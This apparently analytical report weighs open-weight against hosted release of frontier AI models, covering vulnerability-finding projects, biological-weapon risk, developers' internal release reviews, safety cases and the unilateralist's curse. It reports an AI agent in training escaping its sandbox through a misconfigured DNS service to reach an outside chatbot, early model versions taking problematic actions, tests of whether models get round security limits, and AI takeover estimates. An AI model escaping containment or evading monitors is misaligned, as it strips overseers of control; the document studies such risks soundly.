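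Garrity's figures still show that fixes are slow. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the ledger grew from 2,736 entries to 7,349 between 8 September and 2 November, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15. Most of the entries were less than two months old, within the usual 90-day deadline, so many of the fixes may still come. But there was already a backlog in May, when eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reported that maintainers had fixed 75 of 530 serious flaws, about 14%, and that some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

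There are too few people to check vulnerability reports. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described human checking as the bottleneck. By then the company had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, leaving the maintainers to do the checking. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports. According to Poireault, of the 34 that Stenberg had examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor.

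AI can also repair software flaws, but not yet reliably. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious and complicated flaws, using the looser safeguards available to approved defenders. The models rarely closed every route of attack without changing how the software behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying problem in place. Newer models may do better, and simpler flaws are presumably easier to fix.

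Large companies seem to have moved much faster. In an early update on Glasswing, Anthropic said that one release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Cornelißen notes that the public ledger leaves out this work. Partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to a survey that Todd cites, but fewer than half of the partners surveyed disclosed how many they had patched.

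A single value of μ therefore leaves out the most important difference between defenders. A window long enough for Oracle may be far too short for a volunteer who maintains code used in thousands of other products. Commey sensibly recommends tying the end of the window to results, such as tested patches and the number of open-source components covered. A developer could report these results separately for large companies and volunteers.

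It is harder to tell how many attacks Glasswing prevented. Of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck knows of only two that attackers have used. Early fixes may explain part of this. But attackers ignore most flaws anyway, and nobody can observe what they would have done without the project.

### From software to biology

All of this evidence concerns software. Commey leaves open how far it applies to other fields, and there are good reasons to doubt that it applies to biological weapons.

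The clearest difference is that vaccines take far longer to reach people than software patches do. If defenders need five years on average and attackers still need about one, a one-year window succeeds only 12% of the time, and an endless window would succeed 17% of the time.

Access to a model may also help attackers and defenders less equally in biology than in software. Finding a software flaw is the first step towards both exploiting and repairing it. Instructions for growing a dangerous virus help an attacker directly but provide only a small part of what a vaccine maker needs. A model that was also very good at designing vaccines or detecting outbreaks would help both sides more equally, but vaccine trials and manufacturing would still take time.

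Wide participation, which strongly favours open weights in Commey's formula, probably also matters less in biology than in software. Thousands of maintainers can each repair their own code, but far fewer organisations can develop a vaccine or screen orders for synthetic DNA. A developer could give most of those organisations approved access to a model without publishing anything, though this would still prevent independent scientists from doing some useful work.

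The need for materials and laboratory work keeps out many of the opportunists who could misuse a hacking model from home. But a single successful attack could kill a very large number of people, so a few capable newcomers could outweigh all the other terms in the formula.

How quickly others could find a substitute for a withheld model is also uncertain, because AISI's estimate of how far open models trail closed ones covers only hacking. Withholding a model might barely slow a state that has its own weapons scientists, but it could deny a small group without them its only way to build a weapon. The harm such a group might do is a reason against release, even if states find substitutes quickly.

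## How developers' internal release reviews work

Evidence about danger and delay affects a release only if the people who approve the release have to look at it. Leading developers have written voluntary policies for this purpose. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what early policies shared, including tests meant to bring out everything a model can do, a schedule for running them, conditions for halting development or release, and plans for oversight by boards or outsiders.

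Anthropic's policy is called the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Both cover catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, and the companies deal with everyday misuse under other rules. The policies set thresholds, which describe abilities dangerous enough to call for stronger protection. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical.

### What starts a review

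A review that starts just before launch would miss dangers that arise earlier. OpenAI, for example, never planned to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face in July 2026. Both companies' reviews now also cover some models that only their own staff can use.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and its riskiest internal ones. A new launch doesn't trigger a full report, but Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model "significantly more capable" than any it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model used internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or from automating research.

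Anthropic decides for itself what counts as significant. The company that has to write the analysis therefore also decides whether one is due.

OpenAI requires a model to pass one review before it moves from research to ordinary use by staff, and another before it goes to customers.

### From test results to a written assessment

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the model it withheld from general sale in April 2026, shows what goes into an assessment. Anthropic tested several snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. The company included a version without safeguards because a model that refuses to answer can look less capable than it is.

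For biological weapons, the company combined three kinds of evidence:

- Experts questioned the model and compared its scientific help with that of other sources and specialists.
- People with doctorates in biology tried to plan a catastrophic attack with the model's help. None produced a plan without critical flaws.
- Automated tests measured particular skills. In designing biological sequences, the model nearly matched leading human experts.

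Anthropic compared what people could do with the model's help to what they could do with the tools available in 2023. A fixed baseline like this guards against small increases in risk adding up over successive releases, but it doesn't show how much the model adds to what people can already do.

Mythos Preview did so well on many of the clearest tests that they were no longer useful. Anthropic had to rely more on trends in performance, which it called "highly noisy", and on reports from staff who had used the model, which it called "inherently subjective". Reviews can therefore become less certain as models become more dangerous.

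Anthropic's specialists turn the results into a draft. In a full Risk Report, they estimate the danger that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. OpenAI writes a Capabilities Report on what the model can do and a Safeguards Report on the protections. It also draws on outside research, experience with earlier models and investigations of serious incidents. It says its methods for assessing harmful manipulation are still at an early stage.

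### Who challenges the assessment and who decides

At Anthropic, other staff check the draft for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to do the same. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that has no financial stake in Anthropic and appoints some of the board's members.

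A Risk Report needs approval from the board and the Trust only if marginal risk plays a major role in the case for going ahead. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as one of the policy's special oversight commitments. An extra check makes sense here because any company can point to a rival that is just as dangerous.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own staff, reviews both reports. OpenAI says the group assesses the remaining risk and advises the company's leaders on whether deployment is safe enough. The leaders can accept or reject the advice. A board committee oversees the leaders, and OpenAI (2025) told governments before the Paris AI summit that this committee can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved.

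| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the assessment | Specialist staff | Specialist staff |
| Challenges it | Other staff, usually some outsiders | Safety Advisory Group |
| Decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership |
| Can stop or delay a release | Board and Trust, if the case relies heavily on marginal risk | Board's safety committee |
| Publishes | System cards and redacted Risk Reports | System cards with safety results |

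At both Anthropic and OpenAI, executives who are also responsible for the business make the first decision. Anthropic's formal veto applies in fewer situations than OpenAI's, though any board can overrule a chief executive if it is willing.

Outsiders have less influence. Anthropic must get an external review only when a Risk Report covers a model that can dramatically speed up AI research and the public version leaves out important information, or when the Trust asks for one. Under the policy's strict independence rules, reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and may publish criticism. But they receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so they can finish after the executives have decided. Anthropic hopes to move this review earlier.

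Employees provide another check. They can report suspected violations anonymously, and at least 200 of them see the unredacted Risk Report. Until July 2026, the policy promised that version to all staff with regular clearance, but Anthropic narrowed access because some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. They can see more than a finished report would show them, but OpenAI still chooses which organisations to admit.

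### The review of Mythos Preview

Signs during training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. Anthropic was worried enough to hold its first 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use an early version widely. The review checked whether the model would damage the company's own systems. The model passed, and staff got access on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite of the company's rules, took effect the same day.

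A day is a short time to examine a model of this kind. Anthropic later reported that early internal versions had taken a few seriously problematic actions. It had also found "oversights late in our evaluation process" that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities and trust its monitoring too much. Some of these problems became known only after staff had been using the model.

Tests after 24 February showed how good the model was at hacking. Anthropic decided to give it to a few partners for defensive work, and announced the decision on 7 April. Specialists reported their findings on the risks covered by the scaling policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the final judgement on them.

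| Risk | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low with safeguards, "but not negligible" |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
| Misaligned behaviour by the model | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| Automated AI research | Below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model |

Hacking isn't in the table because the policy had no threshold for it. In a footnote, Anthropic confirmed that its decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Its leaders chose not to put the model on general sale, although the company's best-known safety rules would have allowed it.

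### Thresholds and discretion

The decision shows that discretion can protect the public where a threshold is missing. But the written policy would have done little to stop Anthropic's leaders if they had wanted to sell the model. The July version still has no threshold for hacking, so outsiders can't use it to hold the company to the same choice next time.

Even a written threshold can be interpreted in different ways. In April, Anthropic's policy included a threshold for models that significantly help experienced teams make new biological weapons. Anthropic admitted that on "a very literal reading" Mythos Preview and many other models had already crossed it, since they make scientists generally more productive. The company said this reading did not reflect the danger it had in mind, and it would probably change the wording.

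It did so in May. The threshold now describes a model that can stand in for one of a few world-leading specialists. The new wording is clearer, and the old wording probably covered too much. But Anthropic in effect changed the test after a model had arguably failed it. Publishing its reasoning at least gave outsiders a chance to object.

OpenAI's framework has thresholds for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold. OpenAI judged that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That rating required stronger safeguards. Unlike Anthropic's written rules, OpenAI's covered the danger that mattered most.

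OpenAI's release rules also depend on what its competitors do. Fortune (2025) reported that under the April 2025 version, the company would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously promised not to release anything above medium risk. The change lets one careless developer lower the standard for others.

Anthropic made a related change in February 2026. It had previously promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It now separates what it will do alone from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world may become less safe.

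In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that the rewritten policy broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that it is built mainly on flexibility. The objection is fair even if Anthropic is right about competition, because a promise that lapses when rivals ignore it gives the public little protection during a race, when it would be most useful.

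The policy still makes some firm commitments. If Anthropic is about to have a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Since April the policy has also stated more clearly that Anthropic may pause in cases the rules don't cover.

A company's discretion to be more careful than its rules require is easy to defend, but discretion to be less careful needs much more scrutiny. A threshold works best as a minimum, where decision-makers can add restrictions freely but need someone else's consent to remove them.

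### The dispute over timing

Some outside readers of the policy argued that Anthropic published its analysis of Mythos Preview too late. The analysis came out on 7 April, 42 days after staff got access to the model.

Their stronger charge concerned Glasswing's launch partners, who seem to have been using the model for weeks before the announcement. The policy required Anthropic to publish a discussion of a significantly more capable model when the company "publicly deployed" it. In the system card, Anthropic cited this rule as the reason for its analysis, although it had given the model only to selected organisations. If partner access was public deployment in April, it is hard to see why it wasn't in March.

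Others replied that "public" most naturally means that ordinary people can use the model, and they could not. Anthropic might also have drafted that part of the card when it still expected a general release.

The critics were less sure of their other accusation, about internal use. Anthropic had 30 days from the date it determined that the model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. It had called the risk of misaligned behaviour "very low, but higher than for previous models", and people disagreed about whether that was significant. The policy also set no deadline for making the determination, so a company could comply by delaying it.

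The first charge is plausible, but the wording doesn't settle the second. The delay did not expose ordinary users to the model, but the partners' software runs much of the internet, and a misbehaving model could have done damage there. People working with the model on those systems had good reason to want the analysis early.

Anthropic revised the rules on these single-model analyses in May. Under the July version, the 30 days still start when the company makes its determination, and the rules still don't define public deployment.

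In a 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It judged the added risk to be minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. The three-day delay hardly matters, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing its lapses. But a public policy is useful partly because outsiders can check it, and a rule this vague is difficult to check. Anthropic now commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, which covers its procedures but not whether its decisions were right.

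### OpenAI's review before staff use

OpenAI changed its process after the Hugging Face break-in. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. By August it was rewriting the document, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company considered its original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

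OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out new safety measures for models in development. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes three stages, with a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move to the next.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
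| Internal deployment | Staff, in their ordinary work | The model's training, automatic filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers | The model's training, automatic filters and investigation of misuse |

The first move, from research to internal use, adds risk. In research, the model should have no internet connection, but once staff use it for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages, its source code and the systems it runs on. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk.

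Before that move, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get round security limits. It replays records of real programming work by its staff to see how the model tends to behave. It also tests how easily people can monitor the model. A model that plans to cheat is easier to catch if it writes out the plan in its reasoning. For Astra, OpenAI made passing an alignment evaluation a condition of wider internal use.

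Staff use then provides evidence for the next review. This is one of the better features of the arrangement, because people doing real work give a model opportunities to misbehave that a test designer may not think of. Before OpenAI releases a model to customers, it goes back over the alerts from its monitoring system and runs more tests of safety and resistance to attack. Outside organisations also test its most capable models.

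### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed using them for the most capable AI models, as the aviation and nuclear power industries do for their systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) adds that the argument must be defensible, so another person should be able to challenge it.

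A safety case requires a developer to give positive reasons to think that a model is safe. Tests that find no dangerous ability are only part of that argument, whereas under a threshold they are often enough for the model to go ahead.

If OpenAI wanted to show that a model in training can't reach the internet, it could break this claim into smaller ones about its three barriers: a sandbox that limits what the model can do, a virtual machine that separates the work from the computer underneath, and a network cut off from outside. The evidence would include attempts by teams of OpenAI's strongest models to break through. A reviewer could then look for a way around all three barriers.

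Such a gap appeared in September 2026, when an agent in training used a badly configured DNS service, which translates internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. A careful reviewer might have found the fault on paper, but quite possibly nobody would have thought of it, since a safety case can only cover the dangers its writers and critics imagine.

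OpenAI has adopted safety cases more as a goal than a finished procedure. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published on 28 September, calls them "an aspirational north star" and says it is still working on a framework. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. But it acknowledges that matching aviation's rigour will be difficult, because new abilities can appear at each level of capability.

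Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework called for safety case reviews before the company launched models that reached its critical capability levels. It extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The practice is spreading, but at each company the people who write the safety case work for the developer that wants to use the model.

### Open weights and the chance to reopen a decision

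Reviewers can revise their decision about a hosted model after release, because the company can still restrict the model or switch it off. Anthropic must revisit certain decisions about internal use in its later Risk Reports in light of new information. OpenAI investigates safeguard failures even if they caused no harm, and any employee can propose disclosing an incident. If staff disagree about disclosure, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

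Once a developer releases a model's weights, new evidence can change only later releases. Tse and colleagues point out that many standard risk management procedures assume that the developer keeps control of the model, so a review designed for hosted models will overrate protections that disappear when the weights are published.

Anthropic's policy covers model weights mainly as something to protect from theft and has no procedure for publishing them. This fits the company's practice of not publishing the weights of its leading models. If it decided to publish them, it would need a new kind of review.

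Meta's first framework, from February 2025, mattered more for open weights because the company was then publishing its main models. Under the framework, Meta would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable one of the listed catastrophes. If a model would only give significant help towards one, Meta would not release it until it had reduced the risk. The word "uniquely" makes the stricter threshold depend on marginal risk, so each rival's release could make that threshold harder to reach.

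OpenAI adapted its review for the open-weight gpt-oss models by applying its usual High threshold to the results of its worst-case fine-tuning test. A High result would have made publication very hard to reconcile with OpenAI's framework, which calls for strong safeguards at that level.

### Whether reviews change decisions

The launch of gpt-oss is also evidence that safety concerns can delay a release. On 11 July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the launch planned for the following week. He said the company needed time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and gave no new date. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August.

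This was the second postponement. Altman had attributed the first, in June, to an unexpected research result, so safety was not the only thing affecting the schedule. OpenAI has not shown what it would have done without the extra time. The delay is good evidence that the company was willing to wait for test results, though it only weakly supports the claim that those results changed the model or the decision.

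Astra is a stronger case because OpenAI's response suggests it wanted to do more than look careful, which would have taken much less. In August 2026, after finding that Astra might reach the Critical level, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It launched Astra the next month with stronger safeguards. According to Constantin, the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing needs.

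The break-in at Hugging Face had also put OpenAI under pressure, so its framework may not deserve all the credit. OpenAI's next pause was a direct response to the agent getting out through the DNS service. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October and added two independent barriers. Monitoring and embarrassment may have changed OpenAI's behaviour as much as any scheduled review.

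In all these cases, the company went ahead after a delay, usually with better protection. A working review should often produce this result, but so would a company that treated every objection as a reason to delay a release and never to cancel it. Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos Preview off general sale is the clearest refusal, though the company sold a safeguarded model of the same class two months later.

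Outsiders see a biased sample of release reviews. Developers publish system cards for models they release but seldom describe the ones they dropped, so reviews may prevent more releases than the public knows. Developers may also have overruled worried staff without the public hearing about it. They could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing what their reviewers recommended before executives decided, and what changed as a result.

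## Whether a developer can weigh public harm and benefit reliably

A release review ends with someone deciding whether a model's benefits justify its danger. Even excellent tests don't guarantee a good decision, because the developer's interests may differ from the public's and an honest estimate can still be wrong.

### Profit and the public interest

A company that follows Commey's formula for private laboratories ignores the harm it doesn't bear and the benefits other people receive. The table shows what the formula gives for two imaginary companies that each bear 5% of the harm. One sells subscriptions to its model, and the other sells the cloud computing that people need to run open models. The amounts are also imaginary and are in millions of dollars.

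| | Subscription company, hosted access | Subscription company, open weights | Cloud company, hosted access | Cloud company, open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 500 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Benefit to others | 200 | 900 | 400 | 600 |
| Harm | 50 | 250 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Value to the company (profit − 5% of harm) | 497.5 | 87.5 | 97.5 | 250 |
| Value to society (profit + benefit − harm) | 650 | 750 | 450 | −100 |

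The subscription company keeps its model hosted, although society would gain $100 million more from open weights. The cloud company publishes, and society loses $100 million instead of gaining $450 million.

Liability for misuse would correct only the cloud company's decision, since that company would switch to hosted access if it had to bear more than about 21% of the harm. The subscription company already restricts its model too much, and liability would give it another reason to do so. Commey's measure of harm also includes attacks that defenders fail to stop because they lack the model, but a court is unlikely to make a developer pay damages for not publishing a model.

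A company's preference for how much to share can also change even when the danger stays the same. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of a developer, a business customer and a rival who arrives later. As the customer uses the developer's AI model, the customer learns how to adapt that specific model. If this learning is weak, the developer shares everything and charges a high fee before the customer leaves. If it is stronger, the developer shares less to make switching harder. If it is stronger still, the developer cuts its fee and shares more again, because experience now keeps the customer loyal.

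These equations leave out misuse, yet in them a developer may still choose either openness or secrecy. Xu and colleagues give the example of Meta, which made its Llama weights widely available through 2025 and then launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without downloadable weights. They also find that forcing a developer to be fully open can leave society worse off, because the developer may give up on keeping the customer and raise its fee.

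Some companies have a legal duty to consider the public. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' interests against developing AI responsibly for humanity's benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors could value the shares at a discount because of this duty. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what the company earns from its best models. The duty lets directors give up revenue for safety but doesn't specify how much, and shareholders will probably press them to give up less.

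### The unilateralist's curse

Good intentions would not solve the whole problem. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, imported a dozen or two rabbits for hunting and expected them to do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced rabbits and had not, but one person who thought it was a good idea was enough to cause the damage.

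Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this happens even if everyone wants what is best for society. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for all of them. In their mathematical model, each of N people estimates the value of a project with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If the project is really harmful and each person has a probability p of misjudging it as good, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

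P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose five laboratories have equally dangerous models, and publishing any of them would do more harm than good. Their estimates are right on average, but the typical error (one standard deviation) is as large as the net harm. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, each laboratory has about a 16% chance of thinking that publication would be good. The chance that all five hold back is 0.84^5, or about 42%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 58%. With ten laboratories, it would be 82%.

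Commercial interests would make this worse. If every laboratory overestimated the value of publishing by half a standard deviation, each would have a 31% chance of wrongly publishing, and the chance that at least one of the five did so would rise to 84%. *Democratising AI (2023)* warns that fierce competition and large financial rewards could push developers into rash release decisions.

The 58% figure assumes that the laboratories make independent mistakes. In practice, they read the same research, use many of the same tests and hire each other's staff. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance of a harmful release would stay at 16% regardless of the number of laboratories, and agreement among them would be weak evidence that they were right. The unilateralist's curse also requires several laboratories with comparable models, so it matters less for a developer that is far ahead of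 everyone else.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy that Bostrom and colleagues discuss is for the laboratories to share their evidence before deciding. But the evidence may be dangerous to spread, and people often still disagree after seeing it.

A laboratory that can't consult the others can require a larger expected benefit before it publishes. Its decision to publish matters only if all the others hold back, and their restraint suggests that it has missed something. Careful bidders at an auction similarly bid less than they think an item is worth, because the winner is usually the person who overestimated its value most.

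In one version of the mathematical model with four decision-makers, each should act only if the estimated benefit exceeds one standard deviation of the estimate's error. This extra caution would cut the chance that at least one of four laboratories releases the harmful model above from 50% to 9%, but would lower the chance for an equally beneficial model only from nearly 100% to 94%.

The laboratories could also agree to follow a joint decision, whatever each privately believes. The table compares three rules for five laboratories. The harmful release is one standard deviation below zero and the beneficial one is one standard deviation above.

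| Rule | Chance that a harmful release goes ahead | Chance that a beneficial release does not |
|---|---|---|
| Any laboratory can publish | 58% | 0.01% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| Any laboratory can veto | 0.01% | 58% |

If every laboratory can veto a release, the most pessimistic one decides, which is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues note this problem and compare it to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. In *Get Rid of Unanimity*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2014) argue that majority rule with veto power is better than requiring unanimity. It lets members vote against a proposal without blocking it and save the veto for serious objections.

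Because only publication is irreversible, there is a good argument for a veto that expires after a fixed period unless someone produces new evidence.

Majority voting looks best in the table, but it can't remove a bias that most voters share. If all five laboratories overestimated the value of publishing by half a standard deviation, a majority would still approve the harmful release about 17% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the vote would also be biased if only those able to act could take part, because people who decided not to develop a dangerous ability would be excluded.

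*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a forum post, argues that the unilateralist's curse applies only to people who act on their first impressions. In one example, 15 researchers are each right 75% of the time about whether a risky paper would do good. If they all take the others' silence into account, a researcher who favours publication goes ahead only about 15% of the time. This lowers the chance that somebody publishes a harmful paper from 99% to 43%. A majority vote would lower it to 2%, so even researchers who reason this way would gain a lot from talking to each other.

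Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks existing institutions usually limit the damage when someone misjudges a risk. A chemist who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because later trials exist to detect them. Armstrong makes exceptions for rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, and gives future AI as an example of all three. Unlike hosted access, publishing weights does not allow later checks like those drug trials.

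Acting alone has sometimes done a great deal of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have opposed it. Bostrom and colleagues accept that such cases count against their principle, but note that people may remember the successes better than the failures.

### Deaths from misuse against gains for safety research

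In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Greenblatt (2025) attempted to weigh the public harm and benefit of releasing open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons.

Greenblatt estimates that publishing such models would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only hosted models with strong safeguards had this ability, mainly by slightly raising the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the cost would be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large.

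The case for publication therefore depends on a different danger, which is that people will lose control of much more powerful AI systems. Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. Open weights could reduce this danger by helping researchers outside the AI companies and making the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt concludes that these benefits probably outweigh the deaths from misuse, but calls those deaths "a large tax in blood" and does not campaign for publication. Greenblatt also advises people who worry most about takeover not to campaign against it.

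This conclusion depends on a very small effect. Twenty per cent of humanity is about 1.6 billion people, so a year of publication would break even if it reduced those expected deaths by 0.006%, or one part in 16,000. Nobody can measure an effect this small, or even be sure that it goes in the right direction. Open weights may also help outsiders make AI more powerful, which Greenblatt considers probably harmful. Someone who puts expected deaths from AI at 0.1% of humanity would need to expect a reduction of 1.2%, about 200 times as large, to break even.

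The estimate of 100,000 deaths from misuse is also shaky. Greenblatt cites 30 million deaths from COVID-19 and an added pandemic risk of "somewhat more than 0.1% per year", which multiply to a little over 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an added risk of about 0.3% per year, or some chance of a much deadlier pandemic.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated in more detail the narrower danger that individuals or very small groups would make a virus and start an epidemic. Righetti combined the number of people with relevant education, the share who could make a virus, the share who would be caught or stopped, the share who would try, the chance that an attack would spread, and the likely deaths.

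In the main scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. The annual chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000. Eleven reviewers, six of them subject experts, gave a median estimate of 8,000 deaths for the same scenario.

Righetti's estimate of 12,000 extra deaths is closer to Greenblatt's 100,000 than it seems. It is based on a total of 14,000 deaths with the AI, the middle of a range from 1,200 to 305,000. Comparing expected harm with expected benefit requires the average, which is far above the middle because the range is so lopsided. If the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the average is nearly 60,000 deaths, or about 50,000 more than without the AI.

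However, Righetti assumed no further protection on any model, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of publishing weights. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. They asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000. The Forecasting Research Institute summarises the results in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

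| Situation | Median expert's estimate of the annual chance |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, but leading models stay closed with strong safeguards, and DNA suppliers must screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

The last figure combines several measures, so it doesn't show how much closed weights would contribute alone. Greenblatt thinks much better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the risk at this level of ability. If so, a government could prevent most of the deaths without restricting any model, but until it does, a developer has to decide without counting on that screening.

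The experts greatly underestimated how fast AI would progress. Most expected AI to match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Their median estimate of the annual risk once AI could do this was 1.5%.

In June 2025, Greenblatt expected publishing models to become harmful once they could speed up progress in AI methods by about half or significantly accelerate research on new biological weapons. Anthropic's reduced confidence that Mythos Preview could not automate AI research suggests that the best closed models may now be close to that point, so Greenblatt's argument gives little support to publishing models as strong as those. The argument would also weaken if companies gave outside safety researchers deeper access to closed models.

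### Choosing when nobody knows the probability

Suppose a company has trained a model called Heron, which is slightly better at biology than any open model. Publishing the weights would bring society $12 billion a year more than hosted access would, after subtracting the cost of ordinary misuse. It might also slightly raise the chance of an epidemic that would kill 2.5 million people, which is Righetti's middle figure. At $8 million per life, about the rate Righetti uses, that epidemic would cost $20 trillion.

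**Expected value** is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. By this measure, the company should publish Heron if doing so adds less than 0.06 percentage points to the annual chance of an epidemic. But Righetti's range for the annual chance in the main scenario runs from 0.15% to about 13%, which is too wide to show whether publication would exceed that threshold. Estimates differ even more for the worst outcomes. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports on a 2022 forecasting exercise in which biorisk experts put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen at 1% and skilled general forecasters put it at 0.01%.

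Bengio and colleagues add that the balance of benefit and risk depends on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. A company's owners can tolerate more than the public should, because they can lose only what they own. Morningstar put Anthropic's value at $965 billion. If an epidemic caused a $20 trillion loss and bankrupted a company of that size, its owners would bear less than 5% of the loss.

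**Strict precaution** means avoiding the option with the worst plausible outcome, however unlikely that outcome is. Under this rule, the company would withhold Heron and almost any other capable model. The rule also assumes that withholding is safe. If Greenblatt is right that open weights reduce the risk of a takeover, withholding could lead to the worst outcome.

For irreversible decisions, a milder precaution works better: waiting if the developer is likely to learn something by it. Suppose the company thinks Heron is equally likely to add 0.01 or 0.1 percentage points to the annual risk. The cost is then $2 billion or $20 billion a year, with an average of $11 billion. Publishing now is worth $12 billion minus $11 billion, which is $1 billion a year, or $2 billion over two years.

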